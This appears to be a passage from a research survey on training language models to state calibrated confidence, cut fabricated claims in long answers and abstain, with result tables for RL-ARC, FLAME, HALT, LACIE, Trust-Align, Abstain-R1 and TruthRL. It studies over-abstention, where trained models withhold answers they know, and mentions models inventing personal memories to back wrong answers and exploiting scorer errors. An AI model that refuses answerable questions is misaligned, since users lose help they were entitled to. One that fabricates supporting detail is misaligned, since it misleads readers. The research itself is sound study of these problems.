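RLCR rewards confidence based only on whether the answer is correct, so a model that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still gets the full reward for being confident. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning, r, as well as its confidence in the answer, q. It keeps the RLCR reward and subtracts λ₁(q − r)² when the answer is right and λ₂r² when it is wrong, where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty. A right answer therefore gets the highest reward when the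 model is confident in both the answer and the reasoning, and a wrong answer gets a larger penalty if the model was confident in its reasoning.

They trained three models on Big-Math and averaged the results over six mathematics tests:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.60 | 0.18 |
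| Qwen3 8B | Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Llama 8B | Correctness only | 59.5% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.81 | 0.25 |

RL-ARC was better calibrated than RLCR in all three cases, by 0.01 to 0.04, and recovered much of the accuracy that RLCR had lost. That loss was over seven points for the Llama model, a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In theory RLCR's calibration term does not reduce accuracy, and in the original experiments it reduced it by almost nothing, but this result shows that the loss can be large in practice. Lee and Lee also tested the method by Wu and colleagues on the two Qwen models, where it had about the same accuracy and calibration as RLCR but a lower AUROC.

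It isn't clear that better judgment of the reasoning explains the gains. With both penalties at the same strength λ, the answer confidence that maximizes the expected reward is

q = p ÷ (1 + λp(1 − p))

which is lower than p unless the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. With λ = 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 40%. RL-ARC's reward is therefore no longer a proper scoring rule and has some underconfidence built in. That helps when the remaining error is overconfidence, but could make a well-calibrated model worse. When Lee and Lee removed parts of the reward and tested the models on unfamiliar tasks, the penalty on wrong answers accounted for the whole improvement in ECE, which also suggests a general lowering of confidence.

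On the mathematics tests, a separate estimator, trained on graded answers to judge the correctness-trained model, picked out the answers most likely to be right at least as well as RL-ARC did. Its AUROC was 0.72 for Qwen2.5, compared with 0.60 for RL-ARC, and both methods scored 0.83 for Qwen3. RL-ARC had the lower ECE for both models.

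## Can fine-tuning reduce fabrication in long answers?

Fine-tuning can make long answers much more accurate without making them shorter. In one recent experiment, it raised the share of true claims in an 8-billion-parameter model's answers from 45% to 68%, and the number of true claims per answer from 23.5 to 29. Nearly a third of the claims were still false. Other methods improve accuracy largely by leaving more out, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish these two kinds of improvement.

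### Counting claims

Evaluators grade a long answer by splitting it into single claims, such as a person's date of birth, and checking each one. Professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes per biography, according to a figure cited in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). FActScore, an automated tool used in several of the studies below, has one language model extract the claims and another compare them with Wikipedia. VeriScore, a later tool, keeps only claims that can be checked and looks for evidence with Google Search. Both tools count a claim as false if they find no support for it, so some of the "false" claims below may be true but poorly documented.

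The share of claims that are true, or precision, is not enough on its own. Suppose a model's biography contains 20 claims. Five are basic facts, four of them true, and the other 15 are details, eight of them true. Here are two ways of cutting it:

| Version | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 claims | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Basic facts only | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Doubtful claims removed | 10 | 2 | 83% |

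Keeping only the basic facts raises precision by shortening the answer, without identifying which details are wrong, and it removes eight true claims along with seven false ones. Removing the doubtful claims gives similar precision but keeps ten of the twelve true claims, which is possible only if the model can distinguish, to some extent, its wrong details from its correct ones. Precision should therefore be reported with the number of true claims.

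An answer can score well on both precision and the number of true claims even when most of it is off topic. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) asked a model they were training who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Someone therefore also has to judge whether the answer addresses the question.

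### Preferring the more accurate draft

Tian and colleagues' method needs no human labels. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims. They then used FActScore to score each biography by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. In every pair of biographies of the same person, the higher-scoring one became the preferred answer, which gives up to 45 pairs per person. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. They did the same with answers to questions about 150 medical conditions.

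A second version doesn't use Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question. For example, the claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello becomes a question about which instrument he plays. The model answers the question 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers that match the most common one. One biography is preferred over another if the model answers the questions about its claims more consistently.

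The test covered 59 other people and 50 other conditions. For Llama-2 7B, the average answer contained:

| Training | Biographies: true | false | share true | Medical: true | false | share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 64% |
| Meta's own chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 75% | 9.6 | 5.5 | 64% |
| Pairs scored with Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 90% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78% |
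| Pairs scored by consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 85% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70% |

Compared with the chat version, the share of false claims was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers. Training on the Wikipedia-scored pairs also produced more true claims than supervised training alone, so the model did not just write less. Training on the consistency scores removed about as many false claims from biographies, but it also removed one true claim. These scores contain no outside information, so the gain must come from something the model could already do.

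The gains are likely to be smaller for a model that has already been tuned for chat. When Tian and colleagues applied the Wikipedia-scored training to the chat version, the share of true claims in its biographies rose from 75% to 83%. Its medical answers hardly changed, going from an average of 9.6 true and 5.5 false claims per answer to 9.4 and 5.3.

A model trained on an automatic score may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. To test for this, Tian and colleagues paid people to check answers from the older Llama-1 model. The checkers found that the share of true claims rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers. The medical gain was larger when measured by FActScore (27 points rather than 18), but the improvement was clearly real.

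### Why more accurate training text can backfire

It might seem simpler to train the model on better biographies than it can write. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tried this with Llama-2 7B. They gave the model retrieved documents to read, which made its biographies much more accurate, and then trained it to write such biographies without the documents. For comparison, they also trained it on its own unaided text:

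| Llama-2 7B | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39% |
| No training, with documents to read | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55% |
| Supervised on its own text | 13.4 | 21.8 | 38% |
| Supervised on text written with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 | 36% |
| DPO, its better drafts over its worse ones | 15.4 | 20.7 | 42% |
| DPO, text written with documents over its own | 12.7 | 34.9 | 24% |

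In the last row, training the model to prefer the more accurate text added 13 false claims to the average biography. The documents had supplied facts that the model lacked, so it learned to write at that level of detail without the knowledge to support it.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this effect with short questions, which are easier to control. They collected 17 answers from Google's PaLM 2-S for each of ten different prompts per question, and called a fact unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

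The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and then fell. A simple equation fits the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of the training set that is known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Accuracy is about 44% when the model has fully learned a training set of only known facts, and about 29% when it has fully learned one of only unknown facts.

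The damage extended to facts the model had known best. After 50 passes of training on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered 56% of the questions that it had originally answered most reliably. When training stopped at the peak, the figure was 96%. Filtering out the unknown facts also prevented most of the harm. The recipes described below use one to five passes, so they probably risk less damage, although the FLAME results show that the problem isn't confined to very long training.

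In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) suggest that when a model can't work out the answer to a training question, it can still do better by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. On their account, it then gives that kind of answer to unfamiliar questions.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On familiar test questions, the model tended to predict the right letter. The less familiar the question, the closer its predictions came to an even split between B and C. By the same logic, a model trained on detailed biographies of unfamiliar people learns to write detailed biographies of other unfamiliar people.

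This also helps explain why "I don't know" examples work. Kang and colleagues trained two models on equal numbers of these examples, one with unfamiliar questions and the other with questions chosen at random. The first model declined more often as questions became less familiar, while the second declined at about the same rate regardless of familiarity.

Learning new facts may do harm in another way. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work by Sun and colleagues in which, after a model learned a new fact, it became more likely to produce the words of the answer even in unrelated contexts.

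### Training on the model's own knowledge

These findings led researchers to build training data from what the model can already write. In the full FLAME recipe, Llama-2 70B first sorts instructions by whether they call for facts. It then trains on its own earlier responses for the factual instructions and on human-written answers for the rest. For the preference stage, it writes several answers to each instruction. One set of preference pairs favors the more helpful answer. A second set, for factual instructions only, favors the answer with the highest share of supported claims over the one with the lowest.

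Ordinary preference training made the answers longer and raised false claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0. The FLAME recipe reduced false claims to 28.5 and raised true claims from 24.6 to 25.9. A judge model preferred FLAME's answers to those of the ordinary recipe 51.2% of the time, so they were about as helpful. Training only on the factuality pairs reduced false claims further, to 23.9, but the judge preferred those answers only 40.8% of the time.

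The improvement was modest, and more than half the claims in the FLAME biographies were still false. The original pretrained model, with five sample biographies in its prompt, had higher precision, with 15.3 true claims and 13.5 false ones. Lin, Gao and colleagues therefore undid only part of the harm from assistant training.

Reinforcement learning requires scoring far more text than researchers can practically check, so Kang and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate the score. Each true claim added 2 points and each false one subtracted 3, so including a claim raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be true.

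A reward model can also be wrong about unfamiliar facts. If it trains on biographies by GPT-3.5, a more knowledgeable model, it sees many true claims that it can't verify and learns to score unfamiliar claims highly. If it trains on drafts by the model it is based on, the unfamiliar claims are mostly false and it learns to distrust them. The second approach worked much better:

| Share of claims that are true | Biographies | Plots of films and books |
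|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 47% | 45% |
| Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text | 53% | 54% |
| Reward model trained on the model's own text | 64% | 80% |

The two reinforcement-learning models produced about the same number of true claims, but the better one produced fewer false ones. On obscure subjects, it wrote shorter and vaguer text. When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model invented a yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The better model described the show as a series of short films with puppets, which is still slightly wrong because it was a television series.

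### Removing what the model can't support

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues, 2026) edits the training answers directly. The pretrained model writes an answer from a prompt with four examples of the format. Another program splits the answer into fragments, which are single facts in a biography and steps in a solution. Llama3-405B then checks the fragments against a reference, such as the person's Wikipedia article.

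If the fragments of an answer are independent, as in a biography, HALT deletes the false ones and keeps the rest. If they build on each other, as in mathematics, it cuts the answer at the first error and writes "Unsure from here". HALT then trains the model on the edited answers.

To adjust the model's caution, the developer samples five answers to each question and chooses which one to edit. A less accurate answer has fewer fragments left after editing, so the model learns to stop sooner. For Daniel the Stylite, a fifth-century saint, the most cautious setting leaves only his date of death. The least cautious setting also keeps his approximate year of birth, his sainthood and his feast day.

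At the most cautious setting, a single Llama3-70B model trained for biographies, mathematics, medicine and code raised the average share of correct fragments from 51% to 87%. Its answers contained 25% of the fragments needed for a complete answer. According to the abstract, this is 53% of the completeness of standard fine-tuning, which implies that standard fine-tuning reached about 47%.

As a rough estimate from these averages, standard fine-tuning produces about 47 correct fragments and 45 wrong ones for every 100 needed, while the cautious model produces 25 correct and four wrong. HALT therefore removes about 41 errors but also loses 22 correct fragments, which is worthwhile if an error does more than about half as much harm as a correct fragment does good.

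Could the developer get the same result by cutting answers at random? Franzmeyer and colleagues included a model trained on answers with fragments missing from the end, so that their length matched HALT's. They also tested the method of Cheng and colleagues, which answers a question in full or declines it. The scores below are the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness, where 1 is perfect:

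| Llama3-70B | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Random trimming | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Answer in full or decline | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| HALT | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

In biographies, random trimming scores much worse than HALT's selection, but in medicine the selection makes no difference on this measure. HALT also scores higher than declining whole questions in every subject, with the largest gap in code. Compared with standard fine-tuning, HALT mostly makes answers more correct but less complete, and only the biography score improves much. For two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, HALT scored slightly below standard fine-tuning on biographies.

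The labels are sometimes wrong. In a check of 300 answers per subject, Llama3-405B misjudged an average of 0.27 out of 9.6 fragments per biography, but 1.14 out of 7.9 lines per program.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

HALT makes answers more accurate but shorter. Chen and colleagues designed a reward meant to improve accuracy without shortening answers. They were also responding to the inaccuracy of early reasoning models, which work through a question at length before answering. On six tests of long answers, 45% of DeepSeek-R1's claims were true, compared with 55% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without this kind of reasoning.

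The reward for an answer with T claims, F of them true, is

F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term measures precision, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term alone gives a model little reason to include a doubtful detail. Another claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being true exceeds the current value of F ÷ (T + 1). An answer with 18 true claims out of 19 scores 0.9, so adding a claim that is 85% likely to be true would lower the expected score. The extra 1 in the denominator, which Chen and colleagues include to avoid dividing by zero, also helps by discouraging very short answers, because one true claim scores only 0.5, while ten score 0.91.

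VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer, too slow for reinforcement learning, so they ran its steps in parallel and got this below five seconds. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 7,000 artificial questions, 3,000 for a supervised stage and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over the six tests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer to the original model's:

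| Reward | Share true | True claims | False claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

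Rewarding precision and detail without relevance produced the best claim counts but the worst answers, because the model learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. Adding a relevance term corrected this but slightly reduced precision. The study's main model is rewarded only for precision and relevance, because the detail term made answers less helpful and wasn't needed to keep them from getting shorter.

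A version trained with DPO instead of reinforcement learning reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, with 25.7 true claims, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. Its preference pairs were based on precision and length but not relevance. Most of the difference between the two models does not show up in claim counts alone.

Some of the new true claims may still be easy ones. True claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer on the hardest test, a set of questions on which leading models had reached only about 40% precision. The training included no reference answers that could have taught the model those facts, so the model probably replaced doubtful specifics with safer general statements. No human checked the results, and VeriScore provided both the training reward and the final score, although it used different models for each.

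*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids live searches by preparing a checklist of facts for each question before training. It adds a reward for general quality and, unlike Chen and colleagues' method, a penalty for excessive length.

### Keeping doubtful claims but marking them

A reader may prefer a doubtful claim with a warning to no claim. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested a version of HALT that labels doubtful steps "Uncertain" instead of removing them. In mathematics, medicine and code, its answers were about as complete as those from standard fine-tuning, and the unlabeled parts were about as accurate as the shorter answers HALT gives when it removes doubtful steps.

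Hedges can also express degrees of confidence, but phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" are hard to score. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) give a reader a paragraph, then ask the reader to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. They consider the text calibrated if the reader's probabilities are calibrated.

Training Llama 2 7B took two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on each topic, and another model merged them into one, adding confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. Llama then learned to write such paragraphs directly. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the right answer, which is a proper scoring rule. A paragraph that omits the right answer scores badly, which discourages the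 model from withholding an answer.

On topics from TriviaQA, human and simulated readers made better-calibrated forecasts from these paragraphs than from those of a model trained only for accuracy, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. Readers were told to ignore what they already knew. The human and simulated results matched closely, which is some reason to trust the tests on science questions and biographies that used only simulated readers.

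The biographies also had a higher share of true claims than the accuracy-trained model's, which Band and colleagues attribute to vaguer claims. For example, the accuracy-trained model may give an engineer's job title and a date, while the other model says that he made significant contributions to his industry. Counting claims doesn't reveal this loss of detail, because a vague claim counts as much as a precise one.

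Readers also infer a model's confidence from its tone and detail. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) found that models support wrong answers with invented personal memories, such as having seen a film in the theater. To discourage this, they had Mistral 7B write ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second copy of Mistral, acting as the listener, saw each response with the answer hidden and decided whether to accept the answer based on how the response was written.

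Answers ranked highest if they were right and the simulated listener accepted them, or wrong and the listener rejected them. Right answers that the listener rejected ranked next, and wrong answers that it accepted ranked last. Three models were trained with DPO on about 14,000 pairs ranked this way. With the simulated listener, AUROC rose by an average of 20.7 percentage points and calibration error fell by 7.8 points. In a test on 100 questions, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from a trained model and did not reject significantly more right ones.

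Models trained with LACIE hedged or declined more when they were likely to be wrong, and wrote with more authority and detail when they were right, which makes their main answers easier to judge. But LACIE doesn't make the rest of the text more reliable, because the training checks only the final answer. A model can support a right answer with invented details and still get the top rank.

Numerical confidence scores are easier to use than a confident or hesitant tone. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to score its confidence in each sentence as it writes a long factual answer. It reports better calibration than earlier methods and takes less compute to run, but it requires access to the model's weights.

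Wu and colleagues also trained their model to give a confidence score for each step of a mathematical solution. A user sets a threshold, and the display highlights every step that scores below it. They had no labels for individual steps, only a grade for the final answer, so they combined the step scores into one and trained it with the same reward as RLCR.

How to combine them turned out to matter. Multiplying them assumes that errors in different steps are independent. If a ten-step solution is wrong and the model states 80% for every step, the product is only 11%, so the model gets little penalty for being overconfident about each step. Taking the lowest figure instead forces the model to give at least one step a confidence of about 11% to achieve the same result. On BeyondAIME, with GPT-5 judging each step, the results were:

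| Model | Steps that are right | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, no training | 56% | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Trained on the product | 50% | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the lowest figure | 54% | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no training | 89% | 0.72 | 0.13 |

Training improved the flags considerably but did not make more steps correct. Gemini, a much larger model from 2025, had a lower ECE mainly because its steps were usually right, and its accuracy hardly varied with its stated confidence.

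The critic network gave good confidence estimates for whole answers but not for single steps. Its estimate fell when the solution reached a contradiction, not at the earlier mistake that caused it, because the critic predicts whether the final answer will be right. This approach is harder to apply to biographies, which have no final answer that depends on all the claims. Training would need to check each claim, as FActScore and VeriScore do.

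## How much helpfulness is lost?

Abstention training can reduce a model's number of right answers in three ways. The model may decline questions it would have guessed correctly, withhold answers it knows, or become worse at answering. In one recent test, a 7-billion-parameter model gave fewer than half as many right answers after such training, and about nine tenths of the loss came from withholding answers it knew. Other training methods caused much smaller losses.

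### Lucky guesses, withheld answers and lost ability

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 easy questions and a 20% chance on each of 50 hard ones. If it answers them all, it can expect 55 right answers and 45 wrong ones. Here is what three changes would do:

| Change | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines all 50 hard questions | 10 | 40 |
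| The model declines 10 of the easy questions | 9 | 1 |
| Its chance on the easy questions falls to 80% | 5 | −5 |

When a model declines the hard questions, it gives up lucky guesses. This is worthwhile if an error does at least a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. The lost guesses had little value, because a reader couldn't have told the 10 right answers from the 40 wrong ones. Declining easy questions withholds answers the model knows, so it is worthwhile only if an error is at least nine times as bad as a right answer is good. Losing ability is never worthwhile, because it turns right answers into wrong ones.

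*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) finds withheld answers with a second pass, in which the model gets the questions it declined again and is told to always answer. Most models then comply, and the answers they get right are ones they could have given the first time. Some of these will be lucky guesses, so it helps to ask each question more than once. The second pass also misses knowledge lost during training, which can only be found by asking the original model the same questions.

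### A test with new Minecraft questions

In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) used 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft to test three models trained to abstain. Each model received five passages from a 31 March 2025 copy of the game's wiki and could also use its own knowledge. The copy contained the answers to 700 questions. The other 300 were about later additions, such as copper horse armor and the protection it gives. On those, a model had to say that it lacked the information. It failed the armor question if it invented a number or claimed that the armor doesn't exist.

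Two of the models came from Trust-Align, a method by Song and colleagues that uses preference training to make a model answer only from retrieved documents. The third was Abstain-R1, the model that Zhai, Liang and Kang trained with reinforcement learning to say what information is missing. It ran with its own prompt, so Thakur and colleagues also tried that prompt on the model it started from. Accuracy is the average score from three grading models, with half a point for partly correct answers and none for abstentions:

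| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | – |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

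At these rates, the models lost very different numbers of right answers for each error they avoided. Over 1,000 questions, Trust-Align 7B lost about 234 right answers compared with Qwen2.5 7B and avoided about 235 errors, counting unsupported responses to unanswerable questions as errors. Trust-Align 3B lost 185 right answers and avoided about 350 errors. Abstain-R1 lost only 29 right answers and avoided about 300 errors, although its prompt accounts for part of that. Trust-Align 7B is therefore an improvement only for users who mind an error more than they value a right answer, while Abstain-R1 is an improvement for almost all users.

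Thakur and colleagues found that the original model had correctly answered 52.4% of the 401 answerable questions that Trust-Align 7B declined. Withholding those correct answers accounts for 30 of the 33 points by which accuracy fell. Few of them can have been lucky guesses, because the search returned the passage the question was based on for 91% of the answerable questions.

The other three points come from lost ability. Thakur and colleagues describe the trained model, Trust-Align 7B, as about as accurate as the original on the questions each attempted, 57.4% against 60.5%. But the original attempted nearly every question, including harder ones that the trained model skipped. The reported figures imply that the original scored about 65% on the 299 questions the trained model attempted, so training made the model roughly eight points worse on those questions. The same calculation for the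 3B model gives a loss of four to five points.

Models without special training also withhold answers. When asked which creature would make a cave spider run away, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that the passages didn't contain the answer, although the first passage stated that cave spiders are scared of armadillos.

### Along the trade-off or beyond it?

Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves models along the existing trade-off between declining and attempting questions rather than improving it. They drew the trade-off line using results from 27 other models, some run in two modes. For each share of answerable questions attempted, the line shows the highest share of unanswerable questions declined by any of these models that attempted at least that share. None of the three fine-tuned models clearly beats the line. Abstain-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both declined 87.7% of the unanswerable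 questions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted more of the answerable ones (78.7%).

This is a good reason not to expect the trained models to outperform the best untrained ones. Gemma 4 31B declined 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and still attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. But the line compares different models, many of them far larger, so it doesn't show how training changed any particular model. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B declined unanswerable questions at a rate 26 points below Gemma's, with about the same attempt rate. If training brings a small model from well below the line to near it, the model has done more than move along the line.

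A fairer test compares the trained model with a version of the original that declines more often. If Qwen2.5 7B had declined extra questions at random until it attempted as few answerable ones as Trust-Align 7B, it would have declined about 81% of the unanswerable questions. Trust-Align 7B declined 89.7%. By the same calculation, Trust-Align 3B did 18 points better than declining at random. Training therefore taught both models something about which questions to decline, but it also made them give far fewer of the answers they knew.

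The evidence for Abstain-R1 is stronger. Compared with the original model under the same prompt, it declined unanswerable questions 12 points more often and attempted answerable ones only about 3 points less often. This shows that it got better at telling the two apart. The prompt alone had already raised the original model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions by 40 points, so comparing Abstain-R1 with the unprompted model would overstate the effect of training.

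All three models were also tested under conditions that differed from their training. Trust-Align teaches a model to abstain unless the documents state the answer, while this test accepts answers from memory. Abstain-R1 trained without documents. Thakur and colleagues say they measured how the methods transfer to new conditions, not how well they do the tasks they were designed for. But the mismatch doesn't fully explain Trust-Align 7B's abstentions. It declined 57% of answerable questions, whereas following its rule correctly would have meant declining about 9%, the share whose source passage was missing.

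TruthRL lost much less helpfulness under conditions closer to its training. With retrieved documents, its Llama model gave more right answers than before training. Wei and colleagues found that the two-way reward produced 7.8 points more right answers than TruthRL, but also 28.9 points more wrong ones.

### Better abstention or better answers?

A model that gives more right answers after abstention training may simply have become better at answering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, a different group from the one behind R-Tuning, separate the two effects. They start from a simple count:

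wrong answers after = wrong answers before − net answers corrected − wrong answers withheld

"Net answers corrected" is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong. The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions attempted. If two methods start from the same model and attempt the same share of questions, any difference in error rate must come from how well they answer or how well they choose which answers to withhold.

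For comparison, they left the original model untrained and withheld its least confident answers until it attempted the same share of questions as the trained model. One way they measured confidence was with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of an answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. They also tried the probe on a model that they had trained only to answer correctly. They used Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of factual questions, and trained a separate model for each set. The table gives the average error rates among attempted questions:

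| Abstention method | Share attempted | Trained to abstain | Original model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 56% | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

The version of R-Tuning tested here, which adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to each answer, did worse than skipping fine-tuning and withholding the model's least confident answers. UCPO, a reinforcement learning method that recalculates the advantage of abstaining as training proceeds, also did worse than this baseline. On this evidence, both methods gave up more helpfulness than necessary for the reliability they achieved.

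TruthRL outperformed the original model with a probe, which contradicts the general claim that abstention training only moves a model along its trade-off. But the improvement came almost entirely from better answers. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model had answered 84.3% wrongly. Zhang and colleagues also ranked the original model's answers by how well ten further samples agreed in meaning, then withheld the same number of answers, starting with those with the least agreement. Of these, 84.6% were wrong, so this method chose what to decline about as well as TruthRL did, without any training. TruthRL's answers were better in all nine combinations of model and question set, with net corrections equal to about 5% of the questions attempted.

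Training for accuracy and then withholding doubtful answers did about as well as TruthRL. Zhang and colleagues found that this method had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, with an average advantage of 1.5 points. The advantage came from Qwen3, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on average for the other two models.

The larger difference is that a developer using a probe can control the losses after training by raising or lowering the cut-off, whereas TruthRL fixes the level of caution during training. The reward also turned out to be a poor way to set that level. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with abstention rewards that set the threshold for answering at 25%, 50% and 75%. The three models attempted 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of the TriviaQA questions. The model with the 25% threshold should have attempted many more questions than the other two, but its rate was only 1.2 percentage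 points higher.

This conflicts with the experiments by Jha and colleagues and by Mohamadi and colleagues, in which a higher threshold clearly produced more abstention. Part of the explanation may be that a model learns nothing from a question if it abstains on every attempt. Zhang and colleagues sampled only five attempts per question, so the model could easily get stuck declining a question it had some chance of answering correctly. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a milder reward will get the model to answer the questions it had been declining.

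Building a probe requires a set of graded answers and access to the model's internal state, so outside users of a closed model can't build one. Training for accuracy can also weaken the model's signs of confidence, as it did for Llama. Fitting a new probe after training avoided most of this loss, but measures based on the model's word probabilities or on agreement between its answers got worse.

### Losing ability before the first "I don't know"

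Supervised fine-tuning can reduce accuracy even when the training data contains no abstentions. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ordinary TriviaQA answers, and its accuracy fell from 66.8% to 55.0%. When they used standard relabelling instead, it fell to 45.4%. More than half of the larger loss appeared without abstention training, though this division is rough because the two training sets also differ in other ways.

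The loss isn't inevitable. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, ordinary fine-tuning raised the same model's accuracy from 66.8% to 69.5%. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for MMLU, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, whereas they trained every weight for TriviaQA. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the question format.

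The loss of helpfulness also depends on who wrote the training answers. In the TruthRL experiments, Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the models' own reasoning. For each question, they kept an attempt that reached the right answer if the question was known, or one that ended in "I don't know" if it was not. Without retrieval, Llama then answered 31.7% of questions correctly, compared with 32.1% before training and 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers.

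Training Llama on its own text preserved its ability, but its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 56.8%. The same training worked better for Qwen2.5, whose wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 48.4% while its right answers rose by one point. The labels probably limited the benefit, because the strict 256-sample rule produced few abstentions on questions the models usually got wrong.

### Choosing examples to reduce over-abstention

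Zhu and colleagues blame over-abstention on two kinds of conflict in the training labels. First, two questions that the model represents in nearly the same way can get opposite labels because it happened to answer only one of them correctly. Learning to decline one makes it more likely to decline the other. Second, the model may become able to answer a question during training while that question is still labeled "I don't know".

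Their method, CRaFT, tries to remove both conflicts by choosing examples more carefully:

1. The model answers each training question ten times. The researchers record how often it is right and how similar its answers are, which they call its certainty. (For multiple-choice questions, they use the probabilities of the four letters.)
2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on the questions it knows best, a step they call rehearsal, and measure everything again.
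3. They discard the unknown questions on which the copy improved, since the real model would probably improve on them too.
4. Of the rest, they keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest, and relabel the unknown ones "I don't know".
5. They fine-tune the original model on this selection.

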